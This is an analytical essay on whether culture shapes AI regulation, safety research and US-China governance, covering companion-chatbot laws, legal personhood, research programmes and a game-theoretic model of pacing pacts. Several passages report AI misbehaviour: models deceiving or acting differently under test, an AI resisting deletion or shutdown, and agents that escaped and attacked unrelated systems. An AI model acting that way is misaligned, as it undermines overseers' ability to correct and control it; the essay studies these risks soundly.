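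Harm to users better explains what the laws have in common. The products spread at about the same time in China and the United States, and within about a year both countries had rules on disclosure, suicide and the protection of minors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of an early version of Adam's Law, links the chatbots' popularity to a "loneliness epidemic", a concern similar to the worry in China about apps that replace human contact. Some of the similarity may come from copying. New York and California had already settled on reminders every three hours when Chinese officials published their draft, so the laws are not fully independent evidence.

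Earlier rules on addictive technology probably mattered too. China has limited minors to about three hours of online games a week since 2021, and its measures on AI companions use the same language of addiction and time limits. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a ban on "addictive" social media features for under-16s on the same day he signed Adam's Law. Officials in both places treated companions much like games and social media, which people don't generally think have minds.

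Culture may explain some of the remaining differences between the two laws. New York's law is about what a chatbot claims to be, while China's is more about how it affects the user's life. People who believe that humans differ in kind from machines might want a law against machines that claim to be alive, while people with an interdependent view of the self might worry more about damage to relationships. This explanation fits the texts fairly well, but New York lets companies offer the banned features to adults who have proved their age. That exception makes more sense if legislators mainly wanted to prevent the deception of children than if they mainly wanted to defend the line between humans and machines. American courts' strong protection of free speech also gives legislators a reason to focus on minors.

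### Electronic persons

Legal personhood is the capacity to have legal rights and duties. A legal person can, for example, own property and be sued. Legal personhood does not require a mind or the ability to feel pain, and companies are legal persons in this sense.

The best-known official proposal to extend this status to machines came from the European Parliament, which in February 2017 asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Suppose a delivery robot that has learned from experience knocks over a cyclist, and nobody can show that its maker or owner did anything wrong. If the robot were an electronic person, the cyclist could claim against it, and an insurance policy or a fund would pay.

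The resolution opens with references to Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, but its proposal on legal personality was about who pays for damage. Critics saw it as a way for manufacturers to escape responsibility, since a robot has only the money that someone gives it. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, arguing that it overestimated what robots could do and drew too heavily on science fiction. The Commission did not take up the proposal. In 2020 the Parliament itself asked that new liability rules make clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The EU has since extended product liability to software, under rules that apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

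The idea of machine personhood appeared in Europe, which would be surprising if acceptance of machine minds led to it. The idea also reached South Korea, where a legislator proposed a similar status for robots a few months later in a bill that never became law.

### Idaho, Utah and Ohio

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Since 2022, Idaho law has denied personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah passed a law in 2024 with a longer list, which includes AI, bodies of water, land, plants, animals, the weather and objects in space. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems "nonsentient". It would also prevent them from marrying, owning property or managing a company, and make the people behind them responsible for any harm.

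These texts are the best legal evidence for part of the cultural explanation. They separate humans from everything else, which is close to a definition of human exceptionalism. They also fit the finding by Ikari and colleagues that Americans are more anthropocentric than Japanese people.

But these measures also had practical motives. Environmental campaigners have sought legal rights for rivers and lakes, and the lists in Idaho and Utah suggest that legislators were thinking at least as much about water and land as about AI. Ohio's liability rules address the same worry as the European open letter, that a company could blame its machine. All three states also have conservative legislatures, so party politics may explain these measures better than national culture, which every other state shares.

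Cultural beliefs about non-human beings can shape laws on legal personhood when a community presses for it, and New Zealand is a clear example. A 2017 law there made the Whanganui River a legal person. It describes the river as an indivisible and living whole, in line with the beliefs of the Māori people who had fought for the river's recognition for more than a century. Indian courts have also long treated Hindu deities as legal persons who can own property.

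Nothing comparable has happened for AI in East Asia. In 2017, the Tokyo district of Shibuya gave a special certificate of residence to a chatbot that played a seven-year-old boy, but this was a publicity project and gave the chatbot no rights. Saudi Arabia, which is not known for animism, announced the same year that it had made a robot called Sophia a citizen.

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in many countries and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. His applications unintentionally became something like an experiment on whether courts in different cultures treat AI differently. Courts in Japan, South Korea, the United States, Britain and Germany all held that an inventor must be a human being. South Africa was the exception, but it does not examine patent applications in depth. An inventor is not the same as a legal person, and the judges were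 interpreting patent laws that already had much in common. Still, Japanese and Korean judges had a chance to treat a machine differently and ruled as the Western courts did.

### Anthropic, Microsoft and the American public

Americans' views on machine minds differ at least as sharply as these laws do. Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) that Anthropic had banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models from 12 November. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter in their own right. The ban is a precaution that restricts users very little, since it applies only in extreme cases and allows ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research.

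Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In 2025 he called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports his more recent argument that models will become very hard to control if developers teach them in training that their welfare matters. A model that had learned to value its own welfare might have a reason to resist being switched off. But this is an argument against training models to care about themselves, which a rule about how users behave does not require. It would also apply to a model that felt nothing.

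Both companies are American and sell similar products, so national culture cannot explain why they disagree. Their dispute also doesn't fit the popular contrast between East and West, because Anthropic, which takes the possibility that machines have minds more seriously, is also among the companies that warn most about the dangers of AI.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* reports a May 2024 survey of 582 people who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 American adults. Subjective experience meant having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and can feel pleasure or pain. The median AI researcher thought there was a 1 per cent chance that some AI system already had it, and the median member of the public thought there was a 5 per cent chance. For 2100, the medians were 70 per cent among researchers and 60 per cent among the public.

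The two groups' average forecasts for 2100 were less than 4 percentage points apart, but individual forecasts varied far more. The standard deviation among the American public alone was 36 points.

The groups differed more on policy. Among the public, 66 per cent wanted governments to regulate AI systems with subjective experience now, compared with 41 per cent of the researchers. Such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems according to 59 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of the researchers. This counts against the idea that people find it reassuring to see a mind in a machine, though the public sample was American, and people in China or Japan might answer differently.

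Large majorities in both groups of respondents thought that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions, but few supported giving it political rights such as voting. Both groups were split over whether to protect its welfare for its own sake. The median respondent wanted to be about two-thirds confident that an AI had experiences before giving it some moral consideration.

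These answers are consistent with Ohio's bill for now, since the typical respondent thought it very unlikely that AI could already feel anything. But the bill has no expiry date, and the typical respondent also thought AI would more likely than not have experiences by the end of the century.

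## Whether research priorities differ for cultural reasons

Voters, companies and courts all influence laws, which makes any effect of culture hard to isolate. Researchers have more freedom than lawmakers to follow their own ideas. If the cultural explanation is right, Western researchers see AI as a rival and mostly study how to control it, while East Asian researchers study how to live with it.

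Culture could affect how researchers describe their goals, which topics they choose or which methods they use. A Japanese paper on "symbiosis" and an American paper on "control" might describe much the same experiment in different words.

### Zeng Yi's co-alignment

Most alignment training runs in one direction, from people to models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. One proposal for when they can't is to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* that the stronger model might deceive its supervisor or have no reason to keep learning from it.

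They propose to combine outside supervision with training in empathy. Developers would use automated tests to find where a model's values differ from people's, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, to find out why. Humans would make the final decisions. To train empathy, developers would first give the AI a sense of self, including an awareness of how its actions affect others. They would then add theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think and want, and finally the capacity to share others' feelings. This approach draws on the evolution of morality in mammals, which on this account began with care for offspring. Members of the group have run early experiments with agents that put others' interests before their own.

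This is "co-alignment" because people's values would change too. Zeng and colleagues expect AI that matches or exceeds humans to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and they want humans and AI to work out shared values together. If such a system asked its developer not to delete it, the developer would consider the request under co-alignment, but might treat it as a fault to correct in ordinary alignment training. Zeng and colleagues also want red lines that no AI may cross, and they don't explain how negotiated values would fit with a final human decision if humans and AI disagreed.

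They acknowledge that theory of mind could also make an AI better at deceiving people. Their plan to build in self-awareness is almost the opposite of what Zhao Tingyang advises, since he considers self-consciousness the main danger.

Zeng and colleagues cite Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty, to argue that an untrained AI is neither good nor evil and acquires both from human data. But his work is the only Chinese classic among their 57 references. They take their definition of the problem from OpenAI and discuss a method from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, in which an AI stays uncertain about what people want and keeps learning from them. They also begin with the possibility of irreversible catastrophe, so their proposal for coexistence does not assume that AI is harmless.

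### Coexistence as a fallback in Japan

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, is more pessimistic about control. Yamakawa's June 2024 essay, *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, starts from the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes. In *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024) warn that such an AI might put its own survival ahead of human values. Yamakawa accepts that someone may still find a way to control superintelligence, or that humanity may decide not to build it, and that either outcome would make this research unnecessary.

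*The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes some of Yamakawa's proposals. One is an "AI immune system", in which AIs would monitor and restrain rogue AIs. Another is an international framework for humans and AIs to defend themselves jointly. Decentralised human groups that AIs trust would help lead a transition from human government to shared government and eventually to government by AI.

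One approach to safety is to train each AI to do what people want. Yamakawa's proposed immune system would instead rely on most AIs being well disposed enough to restrain the rest. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) offers a "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis" that advanced AI may develop benevolent values under certain conditions. If the hypothesis is wrong, the AIs meant to restrain the others could join them instead. In an online discussion of *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, one commenter objected that people could not live as equals with a superintelligence without first solving alignment or control. Another replied that the manifesto does not assume equality and implies more work on alignment and control.

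According to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, Yamakawa's plan begins by accepting that humanity holds no privileged position and cannot fully control AI. But he also warns that frontier AI may escape control and threaten humanity. A Western pessimist could reach the same conclusion just by forecasting how powerful AI will become.

It is also unclear how many Japanese researchers share this programme. Yamakawa is a director of the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese group whose aims include overcoming "risks that lie between AI and humanity", according to slides by its chair (Takahashi, 2024). One of the network's chapters is about symbiosis, but in January 2026 the network was still inviting people to join the chapter's research, help run it or donate to it (AI Alignment Network, 2026). The chapter is therefore weak evidence of a national priority.

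The Japanese government's Moonshot programme is better evidence, because it is publicly funded. One of its goals is to develop robots by 2050 that learn by themselves and act alongside people. An interim target for 2030 is a robot that at least 90 per cent of people feel comfortable with in certain settings. The wording presents robots as companions, but Moonshot is mainly a technology programme, and a robot can make people comfortable without being safe. Japan's shortage of workers would also be reason enough to fund the programme, whatever the country's cultural views of robots.

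### What Chinese safety researchers publish

Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on frontier AI safety, which suggests that they are not less interested in controlling AI. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, has counted these papers for several years. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 a month and 11 key research groups. Its July 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key groups, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Lab, which has state backing, helped write about one paper in ten.

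Monthly output of Chinese AI safety papers nearly quadrupled in two years. But single months can mislead, since researchers often release papers around conference deadlines. Chinese AI research as a whole has also grown quickly, and the counts don't show what share of it is about safety.

There is also no good foreign figure to compare them with. Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a July 2026 trip, estimates that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries publish between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month. That range is so wide that China could be level with these countries or far behind.

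The topics of Chinese safety research are more informative than the number of papers. In 2024 Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers were already testing language models for power-seeking and self-awareness. Later Chinese papers listed by Cognitive Revolution cover deception, models that copy themselves, and models that behave differently when they detect a test. One, on "moral indifference", examines the gap between a model's obedient behaviour and its internal workings. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, reports that Shanghai AI Lab assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and reached findings similar to those of Western laboratories. According to AI Safety in China, the state think tank CAICT added self-awareness, deception and loss of control to a benchmark in February 2026.

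Some of this similarity is deliberate. The podcast's host attended the launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua University, where speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as their models and credited American and British groups on their slides. Chinese papers are therefore not independent evidence that people in every culture arrive at the same worries, but they do show that Chinese researchers readily take up questions about control.

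Companies have been slower than researchers, at least in public. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine of the 31 had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the period includes years when few developers anywhere published such results. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) suggests practical reasons: Chinese laboratories treat safety largely as complying with rules, and a shortage of computing power leaves less for testing.

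Company practice does not divide neatly between East and West either. The podcast Cognitive Revolution reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have much stronger safeguards than Chinese developers, but that most of the gap between the American average and Chinese developers disappears when those two companies are excluded. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, so the podcast has an interest in presenting Anthropic's safeguards as strong.

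### Five safety bodies and the question of AI welfare

Governments set research priorities more directly through their AI safety bodies. Their main lines of work differ, but not as the cultural explanation predicts.

| Country | Body | Founded | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Testing for misuse and loss of control; research on control and alignment |
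| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 2023 | Since 2025, mainly cyber, biological and chemical risks, and foreign models |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Guides to evaluating AI and testing it against attack |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Evaluation and research on technical limits, misuse and loss of control |
| China | AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | A network of existing institutions that also represents China abroad |

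None of these bodies focuses mainly on coexistence with machine minds. South Korea's institute named loss of control among the risks it was set up to address. The American institute turned towards national security after President Trump returned to office. Japan's guides cover topics such as fairness, privacy and harmful output, which a European regulator might also address.

China's AI safety body is the hardest to compare with the others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the body launched in February 2025 as China's self-described counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, when discussion of catastrophic risks in China was becoming more concrete.

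Scientists from several of these countries have also agreed on a common list of research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), whose steering committee includes Chinese and Western scientists, has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control. Such a list may leave out whatever its contributors could not agree on, so it is better evidence that their priorities overlap than that they are identical.

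Research on AI welfare is stronger evidence against the simple contrast. Much of the best-known work on whether AI can be harmed comes from the United States and Britain, where people would have little reason to ask the question if they saw AI only as a rival. In 2024 the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and several colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that companies should prepare for the possibility that some systems will soon have morally significant interests. Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare in 2025 and banned cruelty to its models the following year.

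Funding may explain differences in research priorities better than culture does. Cognitive Revolution describes an American system in which a few people can persuade one wealthy patron to support an unpopular idea for a decade. China has no equivalent, and 20 of the 28 key groups Concordia AI counted are at universities. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino, who wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money". A Chinese researcher who wanted to study whether AI can suffer might be unable to get funding even if they held the same beliefs as an American colleague.

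### Robots, chips and science fiction

Researchers' expectations about what advanced AI will look like could also affect which dangers they study. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, explains those expectations largely by material conditions. It describes the American route to AGI as a software loop in which AI writes code and does research to produce a better AI, which does the next round faster. Many Chinese scientists instead describe a loop through the physical world. A model takes in sights, sounds and words, predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, and acts through a robot. Developers then use the result to improve the model.

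The software loop needs a great deal of computing power, which American companies have and Chinese companies lack. The physical loop needs robots, factories and places to use them, which China has in abundance. The physical loop is also slower, which would give China time to improve its chips. Other accounts support parts of this explanation. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes developers in Wuhan who expect AGI to emerge from AI's contact with real-world activity, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to industry constraints and government policy.

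Qian thinks that chip constraints, government priorities and sincere beliefs developed together. Her examples suggest that belief sometimes came first. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University pioneered research on AI with a body in China in the 1980s, decades before the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022. The resulting shortage could have made his idea more popular, but it can't explain why he began the research.

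The contrast is also weaker in practice than in speeches. MiniMax, a Chinese company, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, although by most technical readings both were attempting it. The difference in vocabulary may also be fading. By September, TC260 had put the term in the preface to its framework, and Martin Chorzempa had told Thompson that some Chinese companies mentioned it in calls with investors.

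In his cultural explanation, Jordan Schneider says the science fiction that shaped Western developers was not about killer robots. He mentions Iain M. Banks and *The Player of Games*, a novel set partly in a society where people live comfortably alongside benevolent machines far more intelligent than they are. If such books shaped Western developers, they should have left them hopeful about living with AI, which is the attitude that popular comparisons with the West attribute to East Asia.

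Such stories also cross national borders. *Topology of "China AI"* profiles an engineer at a large Chinese technology company who loves the American series *Westworld* and the debates on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI. He is only one person, but he shows that a Chinese developer can grow attached to the same fiction and arguments as an American one.

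Researchers could test both explanations by following scientists who move between countries. If Chinese scientists who join American laboratories soon expect a software-driven leap, their surroundings probably matter more than their upbringing. If they still expect AGI to come through robots, culture or early training would be the more likely explanation. Self-selection would complicate the result, because scientists who already believe in the software route are more likely to move to California. Researchers could also test Qian's argument by checking whether Chinese interest in the software route grows when chips become easier to get.

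Schneider's view is harder to test. Asking developers what they read as teenagers would not be enough, since children already fascinated by computers choose different books from other children. A stronger study would compare people with similar early interests who had different access to the books, for example because a translation reached one country years before another.

### Words, topics and methods

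The clearest documented difference is in how researchers describe their goals. Zeng and Yamakawa make symbiosis the aim of their research, while the British institute and many American groups speak of control and alignment. The evidence comes from a few prominent authors, and nobody seems to have counted how often researchers in each country use these terms.

AI safety research topics overlap heavily across countries. There are some signs that Chinese research emphasizes robots, such as two recent papers on attacks against the models that control them, but China's robotics industry could explain that without beliefs about machine minds.

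The one reported difference in methods is the opposite of what the cultural explanation predicts. Some developers try to make an AI safe by giving it clear rules and training it to comply and accept correction. Others try to give it a good character, so that it will behave well where no rule applies. Cognitive Revolution found that the Chinese safety community firmly favors rules, though researchers from a Confucian culture might be expected to prefer character. Anthropic, an American company, has written a "constitution" that describes the character it wants its models to have. The host asked repeatedly whether anyone in China was working on a Confucian equivalent and found nobody. One professor explained that his generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy, because "we're all engineers".

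These are one visitor's impressions from two weeks of mostly anonymous conversations, and Zeng's work on empathy is a clear exception to them. Researchers could compare the countries more reliably by taking a random sample of safety papers from each, removing the authors' names and the statements of purpose, and having reviewers classify the experiments. If the reviewers could not tell which papers were about symbiosis and which were about control, the countries would differ only in how they describe their research.

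## Whether cultural differences stand in the way of international safety agreements

Chinese and Western scientists can endorse the same list of research priorities because the list requires no sacrifice from their governments, but a pact to slow AI development would require a large one. The cultural explanation ends with the claim that differences in how countries see machines make such pacts harder to reach. This could be true even if culture has had little effect on national laws, because negotiators who disagree about what a machine is might also disagree about what to fear from it.

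### Disagreeing about values or about danger

Coeckelbergh (2025) argues in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* that governments outside the West may block global rules because they think existing AI ethics ignores their values, or even continues colonialism by other means. The usual response is to appeal to human rights. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, doubts that this is enough, because Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda and some cultures give more weight to the community than to the individual. Sharing a word may not settle disagreements either, since people have used "dignity" both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

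Governments can often agree on a treaty without settling their disagreements about values. For example, two governments with different ideas of privacy could still agree to limit how fast their companies train more powerful models. Disagreements about danger are harder to set aside, because a government that expects machines to be harmless has little reason to accept limits meant to protect against them.

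Coeckelbergh thinks the main obstacles to global governance are geopolitical. If moral dialogue fails, he suggests a contract in the spirit of Thomas Hobbes, in which governments accept a few minimal rules because all of them would be worse off without any.

ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone, Zeng Yi and colleagues were more hopeful in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argue that people often underestimate how much misunderstanding undermines trust between East Asia and the West, and overestimate the role of fundamental disagreement. Western reports, for example, often described China's social credit system as a single score for every citizen, when it was a collection of local trials and blacklists. They also argue that governments can sometimes agree on a practice without agreeing on the reasons for it. Buddhists and Christians, for instance,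 could have different reasons for supporting a ban on letting machines launch nuclear missiles.

### Two states and one pact

A simplified example shows when beliefs would block a pact and when something else would. Two states each choose to race or to pace, which means slowing frontier AI development by agreement. If both pace, each gets 0. If both race, each gains 5. If only one races, it gains 20 because it takes the lead, and the other gains nothing. Whether one state races or both do, there is the same chance *p* of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100.

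| What happens | Value to the state | If *p* is 2% | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 5 − 100*p* | 3 | −5 | −20 |
| It races alone | 20 − 100*p* | 18 | 10 | −5 |
| It paces alone | −100*p* | −2 | −10 | −25 |

A state prefers a pact to a shared race if it estimates *p* to be above 5 per cent. But if nobody can check whether it is complying, it will keep the pact only if it estimates *p* to be above 20 per cent, because below that it would do better by racing alone.

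If one state puts the risk of catastrophe from an AI race at 10 per cent and another puts it at 2 per cent, this disagreement prevents an agreement. The second state expects to gain even if both race, and inspections would not change that expectation. If the two estimates differ for cultural reasons, culture is the obstacle.

If both states say 10 per cent, both want the pact and each would cheat on it. The obstacle is then verification, or checking that the other side keeps the agreement. Suppose each state has a chance *q* of detecting cheating early enough to race too, which leaves the cheat with 5 instead of 20. Cheating is then worth 20 − 15*q* − 100*p* on average. With *p* at 10 per cent, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection is above two-thirds.

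Beliefs also affect how reliably checks must detect cheating. A detection chance just above one-third is enough to make cheating unattractive to a state that puts *p* at 15 per cent, but the chance must be above four-fifths for a state that puts *p* at 8 per cent. A culture that made officials somewhat calmer could therefore make a pact harder to police without making it impossible.

If both states put the figure at 25 per cent, neither would break an agreement that the other kept, but each would still race if it expected the other to. The remedies that ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend, such as translating key documents and exchanging researchers, would help most in this case, because mistrust is the only obstacle to an agreement. They would help less at 10 per cent, because each state would be right to suspect the other of cheating.

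### Amodei's call for pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies described a situation similar to the case in which both states say 10 per cent. They wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

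Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the idea on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had attacked systems unrelated to their task. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

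Pacing in this sense does not mean stopping. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
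2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. The third step depends on China, and Amodei's other aims made that step harder for China to accept. According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and still supported export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic has also argued in a policy paper that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI.

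### Objections in China and the United States

China's foreign ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering, but Chinese experts raised a more specific objection. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that AI governance should not be used to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

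The country that is behind might refuse a pact even if it is just as afraid as its rival. Suppose we change the example slightly, so that both countries put the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent and a shared race is worth −3 to each. The pact is worth 0 to the leader but −4 to the follower, because it would freeze the leader's advantage. The leader then prefers the pact, and the follower prefers the race.

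President Trump also refused to slow down. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called critics of AI "very negative forces" and said the scenarios they described would not happen. He also said he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed guardrails but warned that losing the lead would threaten national security. Later that week Trump called fears of extinction a "hoax", The News International reported.

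Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China is real, but that he doubts superintelligence would give either country a decisive strategic advantage. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, has said that if the United States loses AI to China, "it's all over", but according to Sheehan, nuclear security specialists find that very hard to believe. In the example, Bessent's view implies a very large prize for racing alone. If the prize were 8 instead of 20, two states that put the danger at 10 per cent would keep a pact without inspections.

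Other critics objected to who was calling for caution. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubted that the industry should police itself. A month later, Li Yang's China Daily commentary *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026) described a British warning about cheap Chinese AI as Cold War prejudice and suggested that established suppliers needed a reason to charge more than their Chinese rivals.

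| Objection | Who raised it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down could cost the United States its lead | Trump, Johnson | Strategic |
| AI is too important to sovereignty to put at risk | Su, describing China's view | Strategic |
| Rules could lock in the American lead | Xin | Strategic |
| The predicted disasters will not happen | Trump | Factual |
| The company that wants a slower race is winning it | Karpf | Commercial |
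| Calling cheap Chinese AI unsafe protects Western prices | Li, in China Daily | Commercial |
| The West sees its own AI as virtuous and other people's as sinister | Li, in China Daily | Partly cultural |

Li's last complaint comes closest to a cultural objection, but it is about how Westerners see China. None of these critics said that people could live well alongside machines with minds, or that fear of such machines comes from a Western belief in human superiority. They may hold such beliefs without stating them, but Chinese state media often appeal to Chinese civilisation in other disputes, and doing so here would have been an easy way to reject an American proposal.

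Some people who rejected the plan accepted the danger. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Xu suggested Chinese developers may need to speed up so that they can "also feel the risks". His suggestion is alarming, but it implies that the difference in concern comes from a difference in technology and should shrink as China catches up.

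### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety, after an earlier round in Geneva under President Biden. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks because the talks could reveal China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Distrust can therefore be a reason for governments to hold talks.

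Xi visited Washington in late September. According to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), he said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took as continued opposition to new limits. Surveys find less fear of AI in China than in the United States, so if cultural attitudes explained these positions, we would expect the United States to be more supportive of limits than China.

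The United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that, according to the White House, the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Chinese one refers to "AI" throughout. This is a minor example of what ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had in mind, since the governments agreed on what to do despite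 using different terms.

The incident channel may not achieve much. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 Chinese spy balloon crisis, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on a crisis line and they declined the call. A hotline also helps only after something has gone wrong. It cannot show whether a country is secretly racing, so it does little to solve the verification problem. Thorbecke would prefer companies and researchers to exchange safety information directly.

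Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that they still disagreed about global rules. But the next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

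The two countries continued to compete. Three days before the meeting, the American government took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes export controls and AI chips as major unresolved disputes. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

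In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the hotline and again called for coordination with China on safety alongside export controls. He also proposed a US law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would not need China's agreement, though Trump's argument that slowing down helps China would still apply.

### Belief or verification?

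The situation among the experts and company employees who want to slow down resembles the case in which both states say 10 per cent. They think the danger is serious, and they say competition and a lack of tools stand in the way. Chinese scientists and drafters of official guidance describe much the same danger.

The governments' views are harder to determine. Trump's public statements suggest that he puts the chance of catastrophe well below 5 per cent, so his doubt may well be blocking a pact. But culture does not readily explain that doubt, because his predecessor led the same country and signed an order on AI safety. Chinese leaders speak of loss of control more seriously than Trump does, but they have not offered to slow down. Their public statements are consistent with a belief that the danger is below 5 per cent, or with a belief that it is higher but that a pact would favour the United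 States.

The available evidence therefore does not show that the West is cautious about AI while the East is relaxed. Even if the US government came to share Amodei's fears, China would still worry that an agreement would lock in the American lead, and neither country could yet verify that the other was complying.

### Who has signed what

Culturally different countries have already made agreements, though most of these require them to give up little. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China could easily agree on this without sharing the same reasons, because neither has much to gain from letting a machine start a nuclear war.

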